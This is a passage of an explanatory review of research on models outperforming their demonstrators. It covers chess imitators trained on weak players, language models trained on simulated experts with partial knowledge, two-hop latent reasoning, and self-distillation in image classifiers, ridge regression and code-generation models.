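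Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, set to three of its weaker levels. Stockfish had earlier played several hundred games against the Maia bots on Lichess, which gave these levels Lichess ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. A ChessFormer that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. (Elsewhere, the paper gives a rating of about 1450 for the model capped at 1000.) At higher temperatures, they no longer outperformed their demonstrators. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

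The gain of the model trained on the weakest players is too large to be luck. The model was rated at least 450 points above the best player in its training data. Playing only 300 games leaves a margin of error of roughly 50 points either way, and the ratings of the Stockfish levels are uncertain by about another 50. The model learned from about the weakest 5% of Lichess players and played nearly as well as the average one. The ratings are based on games against a single program, which may make different mistakes than a person would. But the effect of temperature doesn't depend on the conversion to Lichess ratings, since it comes from comparing the same model at different temperatures.

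To find where the improvement arose, the researchers took 100 games that the lowest model played greedily against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one. They also checked how often the model's move was among Stockfish's highest-ranked moves.

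| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's best move | Among its top 3 | Among its top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.61% | 44.00% | 56.27% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.08% | 47.84% | 60.37% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.61% | 54.26% | 66.86% |

The average gain from greedy play was 2.15 percentage points per move, with a 95% margin of 0.17. Most of the gain came from a few positions, some with gains above 5 points. This fits the committee explanation. In most positions several moves are about equally good, so which one wins the vote hardly matters, but in a few, most players avoid a blunder that some would make.

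The table also shows how far real players are from the idealised noisy expert. If their errors scattered evenly, greedy play would find the best move every time, but it found Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time. Many of the other moves were surely nearly as good, but the most popular move was often not the best one.

The experiment also differs from the theory because almost every game is unique after about 15 moves. Nobody in the training data has faced the position on the board, so there are no votes to count, and the model has to estimate what the players would have done from similar positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the model's internal representations group positions by which side is winning, which suggests it can recognise relevant similarities. The model's success therefore depends on generalisation as well as on the vote, and the experiment doesn't measure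 how much each contributes.

### Why the third model failed

According to the paper, the model capped at 1500 failed because the players it was trained to imitate were too similar to each other. It argues that a player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes.

To test this, the researchers sampled a million games from each training set and measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Their measure was normalised entropy,

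H = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y) / log₂ n,

where p(y) is the share of players who chose move y and n is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. Average entropy was highest in the set capped at 1000, lower in the set capped at 1300 and lowest in the set capped at 1500, as the explanation predicts.

This is fairly weak support, because there are only three training sets to compare and positions that common occur mainly in the opening and the endgame. More importantly, entropy measures how much players disagree, not whether the most common move is good. If half of them choose the best move and a quarter choose each of two blunders, the entropy before dividing by log₂ n is 1.5 bits. It is the same if half choose one blunder and a quarter choose each of two good moves, in which case greedy play always blunders.

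All three models ended up near 1500 whatever their cap, so another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing from a string of characters, can't play much better than that by imitation. A model that learns from 1500-rated players would then have no room to improve on them. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for such a limit in *Mixture of Masters*. They started from models of the same size, including the three ChessFormers, and trained them further on the games of ten grandmasters with an average rating of 2817. Even the better ones, which started from a model trained on players of all levels, scored only about 0.6 points per game with greedy play against Stockfish's lowest level. A single illegal move lost the game, which lowered the scores, but the models were clearly much weaker than the grandmasters they copied.

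### Strong demonstrators

Larger models do better but still fall short of strong players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained Allie, a model with 355 million parameters, on 91 million Lichess blitz games. Allie receives both players' ratings at the start of each game, so it can imitate players of any level. The researchers tested several versions of Allie and Maia in 7,483 games against 2,412 people.

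One version drew its moves at temperature 1 and imitated players of its opponent's rating. In theory, an accurate copy at temperature 1 should be about as good as its demonstrators. Against players rated around 1100, this version came close to that, performing at 1134. Against players rated around 2500, it performed at only 2136, so it was not an accurate copy of players at that level.

The greedy version of Allie always imitated players rated 2500. It performed at a rating of 1799 against players rated around 1100, but that doesn't demonstrate transcendence, because the players it imitated were much better than its opponents. The relevant comparison is with 2500-rated players. Greedy play raised Allie's performance against them from 2136 to 2260, but it still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

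The same study suggests that the missing piece was search. Another version of Allie searched through possible continuations before moving, and spent more effort where a human would think for longer. It performed at 2528 against the 2500-rated players. The search used only Allie's own predictions, which came entirely from human games. Strong players calculate ahead, and a model that learns only which moves they chose apparently doesn't learn to do all of that calculation in a single step. This error comes from the model rather than the players it imitates, so a vote among those players can't remove it.

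Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a model with 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or more. When it always chose its most probable move, the model reached a rating of 1837, which rose to 1890 after more training on games by players rated at least 2200. Both ratings are on Stockfish's scale, which doesn't match Lichess's. Badanin then trained 14 copies of the 1890 version on the games of individual top players, but describes the 1890 version as the strongest, so imitating much better players brought no further gain.

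The lack of search does not by itself explain why these models are weak. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), whose design is unrelated to the ChessFormers above, trained a model of 191 million parameters on games that a strong chess program had played against itself. The model reached a rating of 2374 in a tournament between programs, although it evaluated each position only once. It also surpassed the network that had generated its training games, but this does not show that it surpassed its demonstrator, which was that network combined with a search of 600 positions per move.

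Monroe and colleagues also built Maia-3, which currently predicts human moves better than any other model. It is right 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the best version of Allie. Its accuracy seems to level off at around 50% for weak and average players, which Monroe and colleagues attribute to the players' own randomness. They find that strong players are more consistent but harder to understand, and that enlarging the model improves its predictions several times more for strong play than for weak play.

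This helps to explain why imitators outplay beginners but not masters. Much of what a model can't predict about beginners is random variation, which greedy play discards, while much of what it can't predict about masters is skill it hasn't learned. The evidence is indirect, because move prediction measures how closely Maia-3 imitates players, not how strongly it plays. Discarding random variation also helps the imitator only if the random moves are worse than the usual ones, which is probably true among beginners.

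### Only an ensemble effect?

Critics object that "transcendence" is a grand name for an ordinary ensemble effect, in which combining many noisy judgments cancels part of the noise. Goldberg had already found in 1970 that the average of clinicians' judgments outperformed the typical clinician. The critics add that the effect disappears among strong players, so it offers little insight into how a model could surpass the best human experts.

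The objection is right about the mechanism, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues largely agree with it. They describe greedy play as a vote and cite decades of research on ensembles. They also say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise, or that low temperature leads to "novel abstract reasoning". In their additional tests, lower temperatures also improved several language models' scores on a reading comprehension test, but this doesn't change the conclusion because nobody compared those models with the people who wrote their training data.

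The gain is still real despite this objection. The ChessFormer trained on the weakest players plays far better than any of them, and nobody had to combine their choices by vote. Ordinary training on a mix of their games pooled those choices, and changing the sampling temperature was the only other step needed. Each of the model's moves may be one that a weak player could have chosen, but hardly any weak player would choose so many of them in a row.

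The same mechanism also removes some good moves. If 10% of players find a brilliant sacrifice and 60% prefer a safe move, a greedy copy never plays the sacrifice, while an exact copy plays it one time in ten. Training on more players of the same kind doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

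## A language model trained on simulated experts with partial knowledge

More players of the same kind don't improve a vote, but a model can also gain by pooling what different demonstrators know. Abreu and colleagues studied pooling alongside voting by training language models on text from simulated experts. They distinguish three ways in which such a model can outperform every expert:

- **Skill denoising:** the experts write about the same facts but make different mistakes, which a vote cancels out.
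- **Skill selection:** the experts know different subjects, and the model learns each subject mainly from those who know it.
- **Skill generalization:** the model combines facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could answer.

Selection and generalization are both forms of pooling.

### An invented world

The researchers needed facts that no existing model could know. They took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a small OpenAI model replace the real names with invented ones. The resulting graph has about 25,000 entities, such as people, countries and occupations, and 54,500 facts that connect them through 39 types of relation. For example, one fact is that Nerythra's sibling is Glyndorath.

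Each simulated expert has its own copy of this graph in which some facts are wrong. A wrong fact has one entity swapped for another of the same type, so an expert might name the wrong person as Nerythra's sibling but wouldn't name a country. To write a paragraph, the program picks an entity from the expert's graph and states the facts the expert believes about it, in sentences like "The sibling of Nerythra is Glyndorath".

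For denoising and selection, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on these paragraphs. GPT-2 had already learned English, but its earlier training included no facts about this world, so answers learned earlier can't explain its scores. The researchers tested it by giving it the beginnings of true sentences and checking whether it completed them correctly. An expert who knows 20% of the facts would score about 20%.

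### A vote among a hundred experts

In the denoising experiment, all the experts had the same chance of being right about each fact. With 100 experts who were each right 20% of the time, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts', as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had proved for exact imitators.

The true answer wins because about 20 of the 100 experts give it, while the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong answers. The vote would be much less reliable with only ten experts, because on average two would know a given fact, and for 38% of the facts at most one would. Voting wouldn't help at all with a single expert, because a simulated expert who is wrong about a fact gives the same wrong answer every time. The improvement therefore comes entirely from differences between experts.

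The program drew each expert's errors separately, so they were independent, as voting requires. Real people copy each other and share misconceptions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much this matters by training models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced those frequencies would give the correct and wrong solutions equal probability.

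When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. Smaller models showed no preference for it on the same data. When the errors came from one false rule applied consistently, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. Krestnikov attributes the results below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The correct solution did somewhat better against a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, so consistency may not be the only factor. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 53% of test problems after training on random errors and 36% after training on consistent ones.

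Krestnikov also altered names in 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. When the changes were consistent, so that every "France" became "Japan", models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. They preferred it more often when the changes were random, but this is uninformative because a model that only copied the frequencies would prefer the true paragraph in nearly every comparison. The closest test on real text therefore confirms that consistent errors survive training, but not that random ones cancel out.

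### Experts who keep to their subject

Even if most people share a misconception about a subject, a model can learn the truth if those people seldom write about it. Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for two experts, a and b. Let r_a(x) be expert a's expected score on question x and g_a(x) the share of the training text on x that comes from a, and define r_b and g_b in the same way. An exact imitator, running at temperature 1, scores g_a·r_a + g_b·r_b on each question. It can outperform both experts only if

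average of [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] · [g_a(x) − g_b(x)] > 0,

where the average is over the questions on the test. In words, the expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it.

The proof adds the imitator's leads over the two experts. The lead over a is the average of g_b·(r_b − r_a), and the lead over b is the average of g_a·(r_a − r_b). Their sum equals the expression above, so that expression is positive if both leads are. If both experts write equally often about everything, the second bracket is always zero, so an exact imitator can't outscore both experts.

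Suppose a test is half chemistry and half history. Expert a gets 90% of the chemistry questions and 30% of the history questions right, and expert b does the reverse, so each scores 60% overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their stronger subject, an exact imitator scores 78%, even without a lower sampling temperature.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If expert a instead gets 80% in history, and expert b gets 30% in chemistry and 90% in history, the imitator scores 83% with the same shares of text. The expression is positive, but the imitator's score is below expert a's 85%.

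To test selection with more experts, the researchers divided the graph into 5,000 clusters of closely connected facts and made each expert more accurate in some clusters than in others. On average, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts. A setting called α controlled how far experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy s in a cluster stated each fact from it with probability

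α·s + (1 − α).

An expert who is always wrong about a cluster never mentions it at α = 1, but at α = 0.8 states a fifth of the facts in it, all wrongly.

With enough experts and a high α, the model was almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell as α decreased. To see why small lapses matter, suppose one expert in 100 knows a certain fact and the other 99 are always wrong about it. At α = 0.99, the training text contains about one false statement for every true one, and at α = 0.8 it contains about 20.

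The number of experts matters because each fact has to be known to at least one of them. If 100 experts each knew a random 1% of the facts, about 37% of the facts would be unknown to all of them. With 1,000 such experts, almost every fact would be known to at least one.

The experiment doesn't fully separate selection from denoising. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but they again created the wrong facts by random swaps made separately for each expert. The experts' wrong answers were therefore still scattered, and some of the model's accuracy may have come from voting rather than selection.

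### Questions that no expert could answer

Generalization can produce answers that no expert knew, which denoising and selection cannot. For example, if one expert knows who the president of Crystalia is and another knows who that person's spouse is, neither can name the spouse of Crystalia's president, but a model trained on both might.

In this experiment, each expert knew one cluster of facts and made no errors. The researchers trained a larger model, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also trained it on as many as 80,000 two-step sentences, such as "The country of citizenship of the sibling of Nerythra is Crystalia", in which both underlying facts came from the same expert. They then tested the model on about 65,000 two-step questions that needed facts from two different experts and about 6,000 new questions that needed facts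 from only one.

No single expert could answer the questions that required facts from two experts, so even a lucky guesser would outperform them all. It is more useful to compare the model with shortcuts that don't combine facts. One shortcut is to give the most common answer of the right type for the second relation. Another is to name something linked to the starting entity by a single fact.

| Method | Facts from two experts | Facts from one expert |
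|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: direct connection | 9% | 9% |
| Shortcut: most common answer | 20% | – |
| Standard training | 34% | 70% |
| More varied phrasing | 37% | 79% |
| Stating the intermediate entity first | 62% | 92% |

The 34% is weaker evidence of combination than it looks. Abreu and colleagues also checked a third shortcut, based on entities that appear together in the two-step training sentences, which accounts for less than 5%. If the three shortcuts solved sets of questions with no overlap, and the model always chose the right shortcut, they could explain nearly all of the 34%. That is unlikely, but the 62% result is more convincing because it is far more than the three could explain together.

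The researchers got 62% by letting the model name the president before naming the spouse, a simple form of chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning). They point out that this turns generalization into selection, since some expert knows the fact needed at each step. Still, no expert could have given the final answer.

Abreu and colleagues offer a counting argument for why a model would learn to combine facts. It could memorise every two-step answer, which takes one entry per training example, or it could store the single facts and look up two in a row, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed number of entries for the procedure. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should start combining facts once the training examples outnumber the single facts by more than that fixed number.

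Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples instead of jumping, and reached only 34%. The graph has 54,500 facts, so 80,000 examples should have been enough unless the fixed overhead is large. The argument explains why more examples help but doesn't predict how well the model will do.

Examples of combining facts are also limited, because each has to come from a single expert. Suppose four facts lead to an entity and four lead away from it, which makes 16 two-step facts. An expert who knows all eight single facts can supply all 16 as examples. If two experts each know two of the incoming facts and two of the outgoing ones, they can supply only four examples each, or eight in total. Dividing the facts into smaller shares therefore leaves more questions that no expert can answer and fewer examples of how to combine facts to answer them.

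Even when the model generalizes, it only reaches answers that follow from what the experts know. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery". They don't define the term, but it presumably means acquiring an ability that no combination of the experts' knowledge would provide.

### Combining facts outside the test bed

Later experiments suggest that a model's ability to combine facts without written reasoning depends heavily on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models pairs of invented facts, such as whom Russ married and where that person was born. When the two facts appeared in separate documents, the models could combine them in writing, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. Their training included two-step examples for only 450 pairs of facts, which may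 explain why they did worse than Abreu and colleagues' model. When one of the facts was real and the model already knew it, about 20% of immediate answers were right. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial experiments can therefore understate what models can do, while tests on real facts can overstate it if the model has memorised the answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that the kind of example matters too. They taught a small model 40,000 invented facts but used only 95% of them in two-step examples. On new questions, the model succeeded if the second fact was among that 95% and performed near chance if it wasn't, although it had learned every fact. Its early layers identified the intermediate entity, but its later layers had learned to look up further facts about that entity only where the training examples required it. This may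 help explain why Abreu and colleagues' model did so much worse on questions that spanned two experts.

Running the same layers twice largely solved the problem, because the model could then use the same lookup for both steps. A looped model scored 84% to 97% on the questions that the model without looping had failed. The equivalent scores were 66% to 79% on natural-language sentences built from real Wikidata facts.

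The largest models can now combine real facts that they learned in ordinary training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Without writing out any reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions right, while the much older GPT-4 got 9.7%. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) reported an informal test of 24 prompts, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer some questions that took about four or five steps. Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design is part of the reason.

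These results show that models can also combine facts outside simulated worlds, but they don't show that a model outperformed its demonstrators. Some of the people who wrote the training text may have known both facts, and nobody can list what each of them knew. The researchers could compare the model with its demonstrators in the simulated world because they had decided what every expert knew.

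## Networks retrained on their own predictions

In self-distillation, the student copies a single teacher of its own size, so neither pooling nor extra capacity can explain a higher score. In the older experiments, the student also starts from random weights, which rules out prior knowledge. Such a student often outscores its teacher, although it should at best match the teacher's score.

### Born-again networks

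The best-known demonstration is by Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. They trained a teacher on labelled photographs until it stopped improving. Then they gave a second network of the same design new random weights and trained it on the same photographs, using only the teacher's probabilities as targets. They ran most of their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives error rates on its test photographs for four sizes of the DenseNet design.

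| Parameters | Teacher | Student | Student with another random start | Student with shuffled probabilities | Student with weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.61% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.62% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.26% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.13% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

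All eight ordinary students (third and fourth columns) beat their teachers, by 0.9 points on average. A single lead of that size could be luck, because the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points on 10,000 test photographs, and a new random start alone changed the smallest student's error by 0.66 points. Eight leads out of eight are less likely to be luck, though each pair of students shares a teacher, and a teacher that scored low by chance would make both look good.

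The other results are less consistent. Three of four students with a different design, Wide-ResNet, beat their teachers on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, students beat their teachers in five of eight comparisons, by at most 0.31 points. Furlanello and colleagues also trained students of students. The third generation of the 22.4-million-parameter network reached an error of 15.5%, but the third generation of the 16.1-million-parameter network did worse than the second.

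"Born-Again Neural Networks" also reports results for two language models. Perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) fell from 80.05 for the teacher to 76.97 for the student with the smaller model, and from 71.87 to 68.56 with the larger. These students only worked when they also trained on the true next words, so they didn't learn by imitation alone.

The image students also had some indirect access to the true labels. Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally classify all the CIFAR training photographs correctly, so a student that copies the teacher on those photographs copies correct answers, even though the teacher gets 17% or 18% of new photographs wrong. This explains how a student can learn from a fallible teacher without learning most of its mistakes, but not why the student scores higher, because the teacher learned from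 the same labels.

The last two columns of the table give results for two variants that removed some of the teacher's information. In one, the researchers kept the teacher's highest probability in place but shuffled those of the other 99 classes, and the average lead fell from 1.0 to 0.4 points. In the other, the student trained on the true labels, with each photograph weighted by the teacher's confidence, and the average lead was 0.1 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on which wrong classes the teacher gives higher probabilities, but some of it remains without that information.

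### Shrinking twice

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain the gain as regularization. Their theory covers a broad class of smooth functions, but the mechanism is easiest to see in ridge regression. This is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, so it minimises

(sum of squared errors) + c · (sum of squared coefficients),

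where c sets the strength of the penalty.

The inputs can be rotated into directions that are uncorrelated in the training data. Let d measure how much the data vary along a direction. If ordinary regression would estimate a coefficient b for that direction, ridge regression gives

b · d/(d + c).

The penalty hardly affects the estimate along a direction with a large d but strongly shrinks it along one with a small d. This is useful because the data barely vary along the small-d directions, so the estimates there are mostly noise.

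Suppose a student fits the teacher's predictions on the same inputs with the same penalty. Ordinary regression on those predictions would recover the teacher's coefficients exactly, but the penalty multiplies each one by d/(d + c) again, as does every further refit.

Suppose c is 1 and there are two directions. The strong one has d = 9 and a true coefficient of 1, which ordinary regression estimates correctly. The weak one has d = 1 and a true coefficient of 0, but noise leads ordinary regression to estimate it as 0.6. The penalty multiplies the first coefficient by 0.9 and the second by 0.5 each time.

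| | Strong direction (truth: 1) | Weak direction (truth: 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1 | 0.6 | 0.360 |
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.100 |
| Student | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.059 |
| Student's student | 0.729 | 0.075 | 0.079 |

The student scores higher than the teacher because halving the false coefficient removes more error than shrinking the true one adds. One round later, the false coefficient is already small, so shrinking the true one adds more error than shrinking the false one removes. The student has learned nothing new about the world, and its gain comes from the restrictions placed on it, as with the random-weight formulas.

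In Mobahi and colleagues' theory, c changes from round to round so that each model fits its targets to within a fixed tolerance. The pattern is the same, and after enough rounds the fitted function collapses to zero.

The researchers also tested the prediction on neural networks, training chains of more than ten successive students on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten runs for each chain. Accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round, while accuracy on test photographs rose at first and then declined, as growing regularization should produce. The effect also differed from that of stopping training early, since networks stopped at the same training loss as the self-distilled ones had different test accuracy.

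### Can a well-tuned teacher be beaten?

The student trained with c = 1 has an error of 0.059, which is lower than the 0.073 the teacher would have with the best single penalty, about c = 2. The student's advantage in the example therefore doesn't come only from correcting the teacher's penalty, which is too weak. Two mild rounds of shrinking separate the strong direction from the weak one more sharply than one harsh round. To shrink the false coefficient to 0.15 in a single step, the teacher would need c = 3, which would reduce the true coefficient to 0.75, whereas two rounds with c = 1 leave it at 0.81.

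But a student has to learn from a worse teacher to beat the best possible one. Copying the best teacher (c = 2) with the same penalty doesn't help, and gives the student an error of 0.114.

These errors are for new cases that vary equally in both directions. If new cases vary as the training data do, a mistake in the strong direction counts nine times as much, and with c = 1 the student's error is higher than the teacher's, 0.35 against 0.18. If each model then uses its own best penalty, the student's error is again lower, but only slightly, at 0.156 against 0.171.

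Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, study students that train on a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's predictions. They prove that with the best mixture and the teacher's own penalty, the student beats the teacher unless a small change in the penalty would leave the teacher's error unchanged, as is the case at the teacher's best setting. Training only on the teacher's predictions can help when the teacher's penalty is too weak, but it can hurt when the penalty is too strong. In that case, the best mixture gives the teacher's predictions a negative weight, which pushes the student away from them.

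Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, compare the best-tuned teacher with the best-tuned students. They show that no student can beat the teacher if the data vary equally in all directions, because the penalty then shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. The same is true if the true signal is equally strong in every direction, because a single well-chosen penalty is then as good as any number of refits. Repeated self-distillation helps most when the data vary by a different amount in each direction and the whole signal lies in one of them. It can then reduce the avoidable error by a factor of roughly the number of directions.

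Results on real data were mixed. On an air-quality data set, the best-tuned teacher had a mean squared error of 2.01, its student 1.99 and its student's student 1.06, a reduction of 47%. Two rounds of self-distillation also helped on a second data set, but self-distillation brought no improvement on a third, about the energy use of household appliances.

The 47% gain isn't evidence about imitation, because Pareek and colleagues also let their students learn from the true labels and used separate validation data to choose the mixture. For the last student in the air quality chain, they chose a weight of −16.2 on its teacher's predictions and 17.2 on the true labels, so that student learned mainly by moving away from its teacher's predictions. A single round, also with a negative weight, gained only 1%.

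So a regularization gain can remain after careful tuning, but only under certain conditions, and it isn't clear whether the born-again networks met them. Their teachers already had some regularization, and a better setting might have closed part of the roughly one-point gap.

### Missing features and wrong labels

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed a different explanation, which again involves pooling. In their simplified model, a network can recognise each class by any of several features, such as a car by its wheels, windows or headlights. One network learns only some of these, and its random starting weights determine which. If the headlights in a photograph of a car look a little like a cat's eyes, a teacher that has learned about headlights will give "cat" a slightly higher probability, and a student can only reproduce this by learning about headlights too. The student's own random starting weights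 also lead it to other features. Pareek and colleagues describe the result as an implicit ensemble, in which the student combines the teacher's features with those it would have found alone.

The shuffling experiment fits this account, because destroying the information about which wrong classes were plausible removed more than half of the gain. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging the outputs of a teacher, its student and its student's student gave less accurate classifications of CIFAR-10 photographs than averaging the outputs of independently trained networks. This also fits the account, since a group of students that inherit their teachers' features would have fewer different features to combine. But it is weaker evidence, because any student that copies its teacher will make some of the same mistakes, whatever the reason it scores higher.

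Another explanation is that the student can correct wrong labels in the training data. Suppose a quarter of a large group of similar fox photographs are mislabelled "cat", and a model's prediction for each training photograph is 40% that photograph's label and 60% the group's average label. For a mislabelled fox, the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%, so it repeats the mistake. The student is trained on that 55% instead of the original label, so it gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 37% and correctly answers "fox".

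In this example, the teacher corrects the wrong labels if they make up less than 17% of the total, and the student corrects them up to 40%. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, prove that the same three ranges exist in a two-class model. When few labels are wrong, the teacher and student both predict every label correctly. In a middle range only the student does, and beyond it both repeat all the wrong labels. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) derives corresponding conditions for any number of classes and rounds of retraining.

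This explanation can be seen as a version of the regularization account for classification. In both, the teacher has fitted accidents in its training data too closely, and a second fit weakens their effect. Something similar can happen even if every label is correct. Fang and colleagues explain in their statistical review that a label names one class even when a photograph is ambiguous, so labels vary at random around the true class probabilities. A teacher's probabilities can be less noisy targets than the labels. The best teacher is the one that estimates the true probabilities well, which isn't always the most accurate one.

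### Students that match their teachers poorly

In all these accounts, the student scores higher by departing from its teacher. Stanton and colleagues, who argued that a student that outperforms its teacher has failed at distillation, found that students often disagreed with their teachers on a surprising number of test images. This happened even when both had the same design and the student could in principle have matched the teacher perfectly. Much of the disagreement came from difficulties in optimisation. The students didn't fully match their teachers even on the training images, but a student whose initial weights were close enough to the teacher's matched it much better.

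The most informative experiment added artificial images to the training set, with the teacher's predictions as targets. This showed the student more of how the teacher behaves on images whose labels the teacher hadn't memorised. When the teacher was a single network with the same architecture as the student, adding images raised the student's fidelity but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, adding images raised fidelity and slightly improved accuracy. A student that copies more closely performs more like its teacher, so its accuracy falls if it had been outperforming the teacher and rises if it had been doing worse.

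When a student outscores its teacher, its departures from the teacher must follow some useful pattern, since random ones would mostly do harm. *On Student-Teacher Deviations in Distillation* (Nagarajan et al., 2023) reports one from experiments on images and text. Students tended to be more confident than their teachers where the teachers were confident, and less confident where the teachers were unsure. The paper's explanation is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, first fits the directions in which the data vary most, and that distillation strengthens this tendency.

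The ridge example shows the same kind of exaggeration. The teacher's coefficient for the strong direction is 3 times the one for the weak direction, and the student's is 5.4 times. If the strong directions carry most of the signal, as they often do, this exaggeration makes the student's predictions less like the teacher's but more accurate.

### Language models trained on their own samples

In recent work on language models, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so it has no random start of its own from which to find new features. If the teacher's samples come from its unaltered probabilities, the student already matches those probabilities and the expected update is zero. Any systematic change has to come from how the developer draws or selects the samples.

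In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each of six models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained each model on its own solutions. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but didn't check whether any program worked. When sampling the solutions, they raised the temperature for most models, to as much as 1.6, and truncated the choices so that the model could pick only from its most probable tokens, such as the top 20 or the smallest set that together has 80% of the probability.

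The table gives pass@1 scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. Version 6 has 131 problems and version 5 has 374.

| Model | Version 6, before | Version 6, after | Version 5, before | Version 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 34.3% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
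| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 70.7% |

The gains of two or three points are too small to mean much individually on tests of this size. The researchers also compared many settings on version 6 itself, which favours settings that scored well by chance. But the two Qwen3 Instruct models had larger gains, which are too big for either effect to explain and appear on both versions.

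The original models ran at their developers' recommended settings and the students at different ones, so the comparison also mixes the effect of training with the effect of settings. Zhang, Bai and colleagues therefore tried a range of temperatures on the original models. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and its student scored 11.8 points above the best of these. Lowering the temperature doesn't explain this gain, although it was enough for the chess models trained on beginners.

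The paper's explanation distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens could begin a good solution. A low temperature prevents errors at locks but makes the model try the same approach every time, while a high temperature lets it vary its approach but causes errors at locks. The student trains on samples drawn with truncation, which leaves only one or two tokens to choose from at a lock but several at a fork. It learns to avoid the excluded tokens at locks, so it can run at a higher temperature and explore different approaches with fewer errors.

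The scores for repeated attempts support this. The share of hard problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved within five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. If training had only made the model's most likely answer more likely, it would have gained little from extra attempts.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also tested whether the student improves by learning from good programs. They sampled its training data at temperature 2 without truncation, which produced near-gibberish, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable block of code. The student trained on these outputs still scored 48.1%, a gain of 5.7 points, as long as they truncated its choices during the test. The gain therefore probably did not come mainly from information about correct solutions.

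Of the explanations considered so far, these results best support denoising, though it is more selective here than lowering the temperature would be. The gain comes from removing improbable tokens where they are mistakes, and the experiments included no outside signal, second demonstrator or separate random start. Regularization is harder to assess because the experiments don't show whether the improbable tokens came from noise in the teacher's original training data.

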